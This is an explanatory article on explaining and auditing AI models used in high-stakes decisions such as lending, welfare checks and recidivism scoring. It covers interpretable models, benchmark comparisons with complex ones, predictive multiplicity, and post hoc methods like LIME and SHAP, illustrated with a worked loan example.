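# Explaining and auditing AI models in high-stakes decisions

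## What does it mean to explain and to audit an AI decision?

Banks, employers, public authorities and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) models to help them decide who gets a loan, a job, a benefit or a treatment. These decisions are high-stakes because they seriously affect a person's money, work, health, liberty or rights. Many of the models are too complex for anyone to follow the whole calculation, so the people who have to live with the results, or answer for them, need another way to judge whether to trust them. Broadly, they can rely on an explanation of the model's output, which gives the reasons for it in a form that people understand, or on an audit of the system, which checks it against a stated standard. A system that does well on explanation can still do badly on audit, because giving reasons for an output does not establish that the system meets the standard.

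### A score and a refusal

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan. The bank uses a model to calculate an approval score from the applicant's debt and missed payments, where higher is better. This applicant scores 0.10, which is below the bank's cut-off of 0.45, so the bank refuses the loan.

The model produced a score of 0.10, and the bank made the decision to refuse the loan by applying its own cut-off of 0.45. If the cut-off had been 0.05, the applicant would have received the loan with the same score. Even a complete explanation of the score therefore leaves out why the bank chose 0.45, which probably has more to do with how many bad loans it will tolerate than with anything about this applicant. Terminology can obscure this distinction, as when the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) use "decision" in their technical specification on explainability for whatever the AI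 system itself produces.

Public bodies often put more people between a model's output and the decision. In 2023 the city of Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications that looked worth investigating. The Dutch Algorithm Register, an official list of algorithms used by government, describes it as support for a caseworker. A flag did not mean rejection, as the newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains, but it could lead an investigator to ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. A wrong flag could therefore harm even an applicant who went on to receive the benefit.

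The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, had a similar arrangement from 2012 to 2023 for checking whether students with a grant for living away from their parents really did so. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a rule-based algorithm gave each student a risk score between 0 and 180 based on three variables, including the distance between the student's address and the parents'. Human analysts then followed operational instructions on whom to investigate. Explaining why DUO had investigated a particular student would have required those instructions as well as the algorithm.

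### How a model arrives at an output

The bank's model is a traditional model, meaning that developers train it to output a score or a class from a fixed list of inputs. Each input variable, such as debt, is called a feature. The developers collect past cases with known outcomes, here loans that customers did or did not repay. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. After training, the model calculates an output from each new applicant's features. The parameters stay fixed, so the same features give the same output until the bank changes the model.

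Models vary greatly in how much of that calculation a person can understand. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, contrasts linear regression with deep neural networks. A linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a person can see from the mathematics how the inputs produce the output. A deep neural network passes the features through several layers of calculation with thousands of interacting parameters, and nobody can conclusively attribute the output to particular combinations of inputs. Either can serve as a traditional model, so traditional models are not always simple.

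A generative model produces open-ended text, images or actions. The best-known kind is the large language model, which writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the pick is random, the same input can produce different outputs, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note. Each calculation can involve billions of parameters.

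If the bank gave the applicant's file to a language model and asked whether to lend, the model would generate its answer one token at a time, without necessarily computing an approval score. The bank could ask for a score, and the model might well produce "0.10", but it would sample those characters in the same way as the rest of its text. The traditional model calculates its score directly, using a formula that developers fitted to past repayments.

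### What counts as an explanation

ISO/IEC define explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. Official bodies differ on the definition. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that US regulators use the term to mean how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* is about enabling the people affected to understand how an outcome came about. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards institute NIST ties explainability to "how" a system reached a decision and interpretability to "why", but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reverse the two meanings.

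An explanation can cover one case or the whole model. A local explanation accounts for a single output, for example by attributing an applicant's score of 0.10 to high debt and several missed payments. A global explanation describes how the model works in general. It might list the features the model uses and whether each one raises or lowers the score. A global explanation doesn't show how much missed payments mattered to this applicant's score, and a regulator can't infer from this one case how the model treats other people. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think global explanations mainly concern developers, validators and regulators, while local ones mainly concern individual customers.

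The reason given for a decision may not be the one that produced it. ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's choice, from a justification, which is sufficient to support the choice whether or not it played any part. For example, the bank might write to the applicant, "Your income is low for a loan of this size." That may be a good reason to refuse, but income is not why the score was 0.10, because the score depends on debt and missed payments. ISO/IEC count a clear statement of either a rationale or a justification as an explanation, so people who rely on an explanation cannot assume that it gives the actual causes.

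Researchers usually discuss this problem by distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper's example is a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, that produces a reason for each of a model's outputs. Its training rewards it for sounding like a person, but nothing makes its text reflect what the model computed.

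They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. The loan applicant faces the same risk on a smaller scale. An applicant would call to question an explanation that looked like nonsense, but one who trusts the letter about income might take a second job, apply again a year later and find that the score has not changed.

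Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a model. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would do better at their task with this tool because the highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious of the model's answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

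An explanation probably can't be completely faithful to a model. Any explanation that people can understand is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or group of inputs. This seems right, but it requires measuring faithfulness, which researchers can only do indirectly. One way is to erase the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models, and it describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

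### Four audiences

The ISO/IEC definition refers to "a given human audience", and what makes an explanation good depends on that audience. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report on explainable AI (XAI) in European law and design practice, identifies four principal audiences: data science teams, the human operators of a system, the people its results affect, and the regulators, judges or auditors who examine it, usually afterwards. They might ask the following questions about the loan.

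| Audience | Question about the loan model | What would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Where does the model go wrong, and what should we change? | Detail about the model's parameters, features and training data |
| Decision-makers, such as a loan officer | Should I go along with 0.10 for this file? | A short local explanation, with a warning about known weak spots |
| Affected people | Why did the bank refuse me, and what would change that? | The features that counted, in plain words, and the changes within reach |
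| Auditors and regulators | Does the system meet the rules across all applicants? | Documentation, logs and results over many cases |

Some of the differences are in time and skill. A loan officer who must approve every case may have very little time for each, while an investigator looking into a complaint months later has fewer constraints. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* gives the example of t-SNE, which draws a model's high-dimensional data as a map of points. Machine learning experts find these maps hard to interpret, and people without a degree in computer science or mathematics are unlikely to understand them.

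People also differ in what they are trying to do. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) sorts people's needs by the questions they ask, including "Why Not" (why the result differs from the one they expected or wanted) and "How to be That" (what would have to change to get the other result). The applicant is likely to ask both. The same person's needs can also change. For example, a doctor wants an overview of a risk-assessment tool when first learning to use it, and an explanation of one patient's score when treating that patient. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) contrasts an organisation deploying a system, which may want to know whether it can inform employees' decisions and cut costs, with the people affected, who may want to know whether it discriminates against them.

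These needs can conflict. ISO/IEC reason that explanations of a system's inner workings are useful to developers, who can change the system, while a loan applicant, who cannot, is better off hearing about things they can understand and control. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for the applicant may put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the inner workings. That choice is defensible for someone planning a second application, but it would be a bad one for an auditor, who could mistake the simplified version for a description of the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a possible tension between the formality and documentation that regulators and auditors ask for and the simplicity that end users want or the efficiency that developers want.

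In practice, explanations have tended not to reach the applicant. Interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) showed that local explanations mostly went to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release, and seldom to end users. In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that most existing requirements on financial firms still do not distinguish between explanations for senior management, consumers and regulators. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* expresses doubt that any one technique will ever suit everyone.

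### What an audit is

The international auditing guidelines from ISO (2026) describe an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far a set of requirements, called criteria, is fulfilled. The criteria can come from law, contracts, industry standards or an organisation's own policies. The evidence has to be verifiable, and the findings indicate conformity or nonconformity. ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of management systems but allows their use for other kinds of audit, with special attention to the competence needed.

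Suppose the bank claims that its model treats men and women alike. That claim is too vague to check, so an auditor might turn it into the criterion that approval rates for men and women must not differ by more than two percentage points. The evidence would be a year of applications, with scores and outcomes, and the finding would be whether the bank meets the criterion.

The refused applicant's explanation, however faithful, has no bearing on that finding. An explanation gives reasons for an output, whereas an auditor tests whether a claim meets a criterion. The auditor can establish a gap of five points without knowing what in the model produces it. Explanations might still suggest where an auditor should look. They can also be the subject of the audit, when the claim being tested is that the reasons in the bank's refusal letters match the features that drove the scores.

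The result of an audit therefore depends heavily on the criterion. The auditor could instead have asked whether men and women with the same score repay at the same rate, and a model can meet that criterion while breaking the rule on approval rates. Someone who knows that a system passed an audit, but not what the audit tested, therefore knows rather little. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI developers, argues that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria themselves rather than just validate an approach the company has already selected.

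An external audit is done by a party independent of both the developer and the user of a system, and whether it is possible depends on the system's auditability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the characteristics, processes and design features of an AI system that enable people to audit it, including access to data and decisions and the ability to trace them. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability. In the bank's case, auditability would mean keeping each applicant's data as they stood on the day of the decision, the model version, the score, the cut-off in force and any intervention by staff. An outsider needs these records to check past decisions even if the model is a two-line formula, and can check a good deal with them even if it is a neural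 network. The paper adds, however, that explainability contributes to auditability and that the opacity of complex models is a serious barrier for auditors.

The word "audit" is also used more loosely in AI than in accounting or aviation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of whole AI systems and concluded that they resemble evaluations more closely than formal audits. Most lacked an external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. The review counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals.

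### Explainable and failing, opaque and passing

Amsterdam's Smart Check was explainable but still produced biased results. The city used an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of model that prioritises explainability, and the public register stated that the algorithm made clear which data had led to a flag. Early testing showed bias, and the city revised the model. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the system. The city's own pilot was not an external audit, but it also compared results with a standard of fair treatment. A caseworker could not have found the bias by studying the reasons for one flag, because this kind of bias shows up only across many applicants.

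Face recognition is the opposite case. The software typically runs two images through a neural network and returns a score for how similar the faces are, and nobody can read a reason for a match off the network's parameters. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the ministry and police bodies commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test an algorithm from the company Idemia, which they intended to use in a new national matching service. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* quotes the ministry as saying that its newly procured algorithm was independently tested and "has no statistically significant bias". This is the client's account of the result, and it means that chance could explain any differences the test found between groups, which is weaker than showing that there are none.

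The laboratory's tests can detect demographic differences in error rates. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that the laboratory found statistically significant differences between white subjects and Black or Asian subjects, and between genders and age groups, in an algorithm from another supplier, Cognitec. To measure such error rates, a tester needs the algorithm's matches and a set of photographs of people whose identities and demographic groups are known, but does not need an explanation of why two faces matched.

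## When is a model simple enough to be its own explanation?

A person cannot follow how a face-recognition network computes a match, so any explanation has to come from a separate method. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. That calculation is the explanation, and it is faithful because it is what produced the output. Researchers have argued for years about whether such simple models make more mistakes, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the answer depends mostly on the data.

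### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

A points-based scorecard adds or subtracts a few whole points for facts about a person, and a table converts the total into a risk. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives a scorecard that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It adds one point for having at least two prior arrests, another if the number of arrests passes a higher threshold, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A total of one point means a risk of 50.0%, and two points means 73.1%. Anyone can calculate by hand that a 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets two points and a predicted risk of 73.1%.

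A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question, until the last answer gives a prediction. A rule list is a simpler version. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one, which Rudin uses as her main example:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
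- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 30-year-old with five prior offences, the third rule alone determines the prediction. The list is short because CORELS penalises length. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, it adds a rule only if that reduces the share of misclassified cases by at least one percentage point. Cruder methods might use 200 conditions where five would do, and the result would still be a decision tree, but nobody could follow it.

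A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. Each feature has its own curve, which shows how much the feature adds to or takes from the total at every value. Many versions also include terms for a few pairs of features:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + a few pairwise terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here b is a constant, each x is a feature and each f is a curve. For a yes-or-no outcome, the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the total s into a probability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes scorecards as a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive models. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) that Amsterdam used for welfare applications is an additive model.

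Suppose the bank in the loan example uses one for its approval score, with a constant of 1.0. For this applicant, the debt curve gives −1.4, the missed-payments curve gives −1.5, and the pairwise term for having both problems gives −0.3. The total, including the constant, is −2.2, which converts to the score of 0.10. A loan officer can see that debt and missed payments counted about equally, and that removing either one would not reverse the refusal. Without the deductions for missed payments and the pair, the score would be 0.40. Without those for debt and the pair, it would be 0.38. Both scores are below the cut-off of 0.45.

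### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations added. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if it is secret because a company owns it.

Rudin's central objection is that a separate explanation is never completely faithful, since one that matched the black box perfectly could replace it. If an explanation matches the model's output 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the person relying on it doesn't know when. Even an explanation that reproduces the outputs may use different features. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused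 COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, rather than race itself.

Complexity also makes mistakes more likely when a model is used. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter from a survey. Rudin points out that if they mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the surveys will contain an error (about 73%, if errors are independent). COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suggests that many may not know this. With a transparent model, they could see that it was missing.

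These arguments would carry less weight if interpretable models were much less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list above used only age, sex and prior offences, and had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS.

The comparison between the rule list and COMPAS is weak evidence about complex models. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without a standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if it were not secret. The courts seem to gain no accuracy from a secret score with 130 factors, but the comparison doesn't show how the rule list would do against the best complex model trained on the same data.

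In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that told entrants to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on these data, and an additive model won one of the prizes. She also describes work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

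Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

### What barring complex models could cost

The opposing argument starts with the people whom a less accurate model would misjudge. For a lender that decides 100,000 applications a year, one percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 decisions. A clear explanation does little for a creditworthy applicant whom the lender refuses by mistake. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That supports Rudin, but it also means that choosing a simple model can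 sacrifice a few per cent of predictive power.

Some outside reviewers have preferred a more complex model. Prisons in Catalonia assess the risk of reoffending with RisCanvi, a tool based on a simple regression formula. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports that a third-party audit in 2024 recommended replacing it with CatBoost, a boosted-tree method that trains many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

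Interpretable models also take more work to build. Finding the best short model is a hard computational problem, and Rudin accepts that many organisations have no analysts with the training to do it. She argues that in high-stakes decisions, a flawed model is worse than the extra work. She also concedes that her rule, if applied too broadly, could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning might help, since it is hard to make money from a three-line model. Companies sometimes object that publishing a model lets people game it. Rudin replies that a model people can game is usually badly designed, because improving a credit score should require becoming more creditworthy.

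The rule might also be hard to enforce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas did best. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, the paper found no stable ranking. A lender would have to try several methods before it could say that no interpretable model was good enough, and a regulator would have to check that it had done so properly.

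### How large is the gap?

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. The table shows seven of these datasets. LightGBM is another boosted-tree method. TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables. It takes the past cases in a new table as input and predicts new cases without retraining. For yes-or-no outcomes the measure is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

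| Dataset | Measure | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | TabPFNv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | AUC (higher is better) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| German credit | AUC | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Use of shopping coupons | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.837 |
| Maternal health risk | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.784 | 0.557 | 0.461 | 0.437 |
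| Miami house prices | Typical error (lower is better) | 17,554 | 9,823 | 7,961 | 7,711 |
| Aerofoil noise | Typical error | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.451 | 1.074 |

The figures are for combinations of tuned versions of each model, though a single tuned EBM does almost as well. On the credit and diabetes data, the EBM and the complex models differ by less than the variation between test runs. The home-equity data come from FICO's competition, so Rudin's result there still holds against much newer models. But on aerofoil noise, the EBM's typical error is 80% higher than TabPFNv2's, and on maternal health risk it is also clearly behind. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. That finding doesn't rule out large losses on some of the datasets.

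Foundation models have improved quickly since then. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the TabArena leaderboard as of October 2026, which rates models on an Elo scale, as in chess. The EBM scores 1,254, LightGBM 1,410 and the leading foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, 1,957. These ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets and that Kumo-Tabular would beat the EBM on about 98%. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) puts a newer model, LimiX-2-1016, higher still.

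Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a win of 0.801 to 0.799 counts as much as the result on aerofoil noise. The leaderboard shows that complex models are now more accurate almost everywhere, but a lender can't tell from it whether the difference would change many loans, and would need to repeat the comparison on its own data. Foundation models may also help to build interpretable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

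Singh and Castillo trained a scorecard and CatBoost on the same Catalan prison records to predict reoffending, then tested both on 1,881 people released in 2019. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model gets right. The scorecard reached 70.0% and CatBoost 70.7%, which undercuts the audit's recommendation. RisCanvi, whose formula is also interpretable, reached only 55.3% and missed 84% of those who reoffended. Much of the improvement over RisCanvi probably came from the new training data, which covered 17 times as many releases.

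### Many models with the same accuracy

Rudin's explanation for such close results is that data often allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman named this collection the Rashomon set, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which, as *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) recounts, four perspectives on a murder fail to converge on one truth. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it with a reference model f₀, a tolerance ε and a class of models F:

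R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε }

If the reference model is wrong in 20% of cases and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong in at most 21% of cases.

When the set of accurate models is large and varied, some of its members are probably close to a much simpler function that is also accurate enough to belong to the set. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), found that where the set is large, most machine learning methods perform similarly and accurate interpretable models exist. This suggests that an analyst can run several standard methods as a quick test. If they all score about the same, it is worth searching for a simple model, though the search may still fail because such a model is only likely to exist.

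Noise is one reason for a large set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that practitioners who suspect noise in their data can expect simpler models to do well. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on later events, such as losing a job, that no application form records, so a complex model can learn little more from the form than a simple one. The sound an aerofoil makes follows from physics, so a complex model has more fine detail to capture. But the maternal health results are a reason not to assume that all data about people are like credit data.

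Equally accurate models can give the same person different decisions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose two equally accurate scorecards give a loan applicant 0.46 and 0.44, and the cut-off is 0.45. Whether the applicant gets the loan depends on which scorecard the bank happened to choose. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that this may give the applicant grounds to question the decision's fairness, though whether the law would reverse it is a separate matter.

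Singh and Castillo compared the predictions of 78 scorecards of nearly equal accuracy. Two scorecards picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people, while the prediction for the other 30% or so, most of them near the cut-off, depended on which scorecard was used. In the worst case, by the paper's formula, large sets of models that are each wrong 35% of the time could disagree in close to half of all comparisons. Singh and Castillo also required every scorecard to treat groups similarly and to lower a prisoner's predicted risk when the prisoner made progress, which may have increased agreement. Earlier studies, including some on COMPAS data, often found more disagreement.

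The points for each feature varied widely among the 78 scorecards, so two scorecards could flag the same prisoner for different reasons. Each scorecard's points would accurately show how its score was calculated, but not why the prison should use that scorecard instead of the other.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the scorecards assigns. Compared with a single scorecard, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. They argue that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. *Allocation Multiplicity* argues that choosing one model is not arbitrary if the model serves the decision-maker's purposes, though it accepts that the choice may be unfair in other ways. That seems a reasonable use of "arbitrary" from the bank's side, but an applicant near the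 cut-off still can't be given a reason based on accuracy for the choice of model.

### Where interpretable models stop working

All of these models need features that are individually meaningful and few enough to read. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven things at once. An additive model with 1,000 features has 1,000 curves and 499,500 possible pairs of features. A penalty for size helps if a handful of features carry most of the information. Otherwise the formula is unreadable, even though its form is simple. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that even fairly simple additive models become hard to interpret when there are more than two possible outcomes.

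The brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of pixels can't explain how a model classified an image. Rudin describes a partial solution for recognising birds. A neural network compares parts of a new picture, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from its training pictures, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A person can follow the final sum, but not how the network computes each similarity.

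Free text has a related problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A scorecard that counts words would give the same points for "late" in "often late with the rent" and "never late with the rent". The bank could use a language model to extract the number of late payments from the applicant's letter, then enter that number into a scorecard. The scorecard would be easy to check, but if the model misread the letter, the error would affect the score.

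## How are the predictions of a complex model explained afterwards?

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after a complex model has produced its output. The five main methods all run the model on altered versions of a case and record how the output changes. They are designed to answer different questions, so two of them can give different explanations for the same case without either being wrong.

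| Method | What it needs from the model | Question it answers about the loan |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs for altered inputs | Which features push the score up or down for applicants much like this one? |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Outputs for altered inputs, and one or more reference applicants | How much of the gap between this score and the reference score comes from each feature? |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes), and a reference input | How much of that gap comes from each feature if all of them change gradually together? |
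| Anchors | Outputs for altered inputs | Which of the applicant's details are enough to settle the decision, almost whatever the others are? |
| Counterfactual explanation | Outputs for altered inputs, and for some search methods gradients | What is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision? |

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are feature attribution methods, meaning that they give each feature a number for its share in one prediction.

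Suppose the bank replaces its additive model with a large boosted-tree model. The new model also gives the applicant a score of 0.10, and the cut-off is still 0.45. A reference applicant who has low debt and no missed payments but is otherwise identical scores 0.60. The bank can also run the model on two invented applicants, each with one person's debt and the other's payment record.

| Debt | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
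|---|---|---|---|
| Low (reference) | None (reference) | 0.60 | Approve |
| High (applicant) | None (reference) | 0.40 | Refuse |
| Low (reference) | Several (applicant) | 0.50 | Approve |
| High (applicant) | Several (applicant) | 0.10 | Refuse |

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around one case, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to design LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It has five steps:

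1. Divide the case into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text, the patches of an image or the features of a loan application.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by removing or changing parts at random.
3. Run the complex model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

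The fitting step looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the complex model, x is the original case and each z is an altered copy. D measures the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω penalises complexity, for example by ruling out any g that uses more than ten features.

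LIME works on any model that returns outputs. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes. They also used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the messages kept back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would be useless on other texts.

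The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood, which the user has to choose. If LIME gives nearly all the weight to the refused applicant and the two versions that differ from that applicant in one feature, the fit on the loan scores gives coefficients of −0.40 for debt and −0.30 for missed payments. If it weights all four versions equally, the coefficients are −0.30 and −0.20. The first fit predicts 0.80 for the reference applicant, whose actual score is 0.60, and the second predicts 0.15 for the refused applicant, whose actual score is 0.10.

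### Shapley values: averaging over every order

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a way to choose the weights so that the fit is exact for both the applicant and the reference. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from the 1950s for dividing what a team earns among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team and divides the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among them.

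The calculation starts from the reference applicant and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time. It does this in every possible order and averages the change that each feature makes. With two features there are two orders:

| Order | Change from debt | Change from missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Missed payments first | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | −0.50 |
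| Average | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

Debt therefore gets −0.30 and missed payments −0.20. They add up to −0.50, which is exactly the gap between 0.60 and 0.10.

The order matters because high debt and missed payments together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. For the reference applicant, high debt alone lowers the score by 0.20 and missed payments alone lower it by 0.10, but both together lower it by 0.50. The Shapley value splits the extra 0.20 equally, which gives debt a value of −0.30. This matches neither of the comparisons the bank can make. Giving the reference applicant high debt lowers the score by 0.20, while giving the refused applicant low debt raises it by 0.40. A loan officer would therefore be wrong to read −0.30 as meaning that paying off the debt would add 0.30 to the refused applicant's score.

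For n features, the attribution to feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in output when feature i is also switched to the applicant's value.

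Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula gives attributions with three properties at once. The attributions add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if each altered copy gets a particular weight, which depends only on how many features it shares with the original. The weight is infinite for the original and for the reference, so the fit has to match both scores. On the loan data, this weighting gives −0.30 and −0.20 again.

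### How software computes SHAP in 2026

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for this kind of explanation. Calculating them exactly requires the model's output for every combination of features, which means four runs for two features and over a billion for 30. For most models, software runs a sample of the combinations and estimates the rest.

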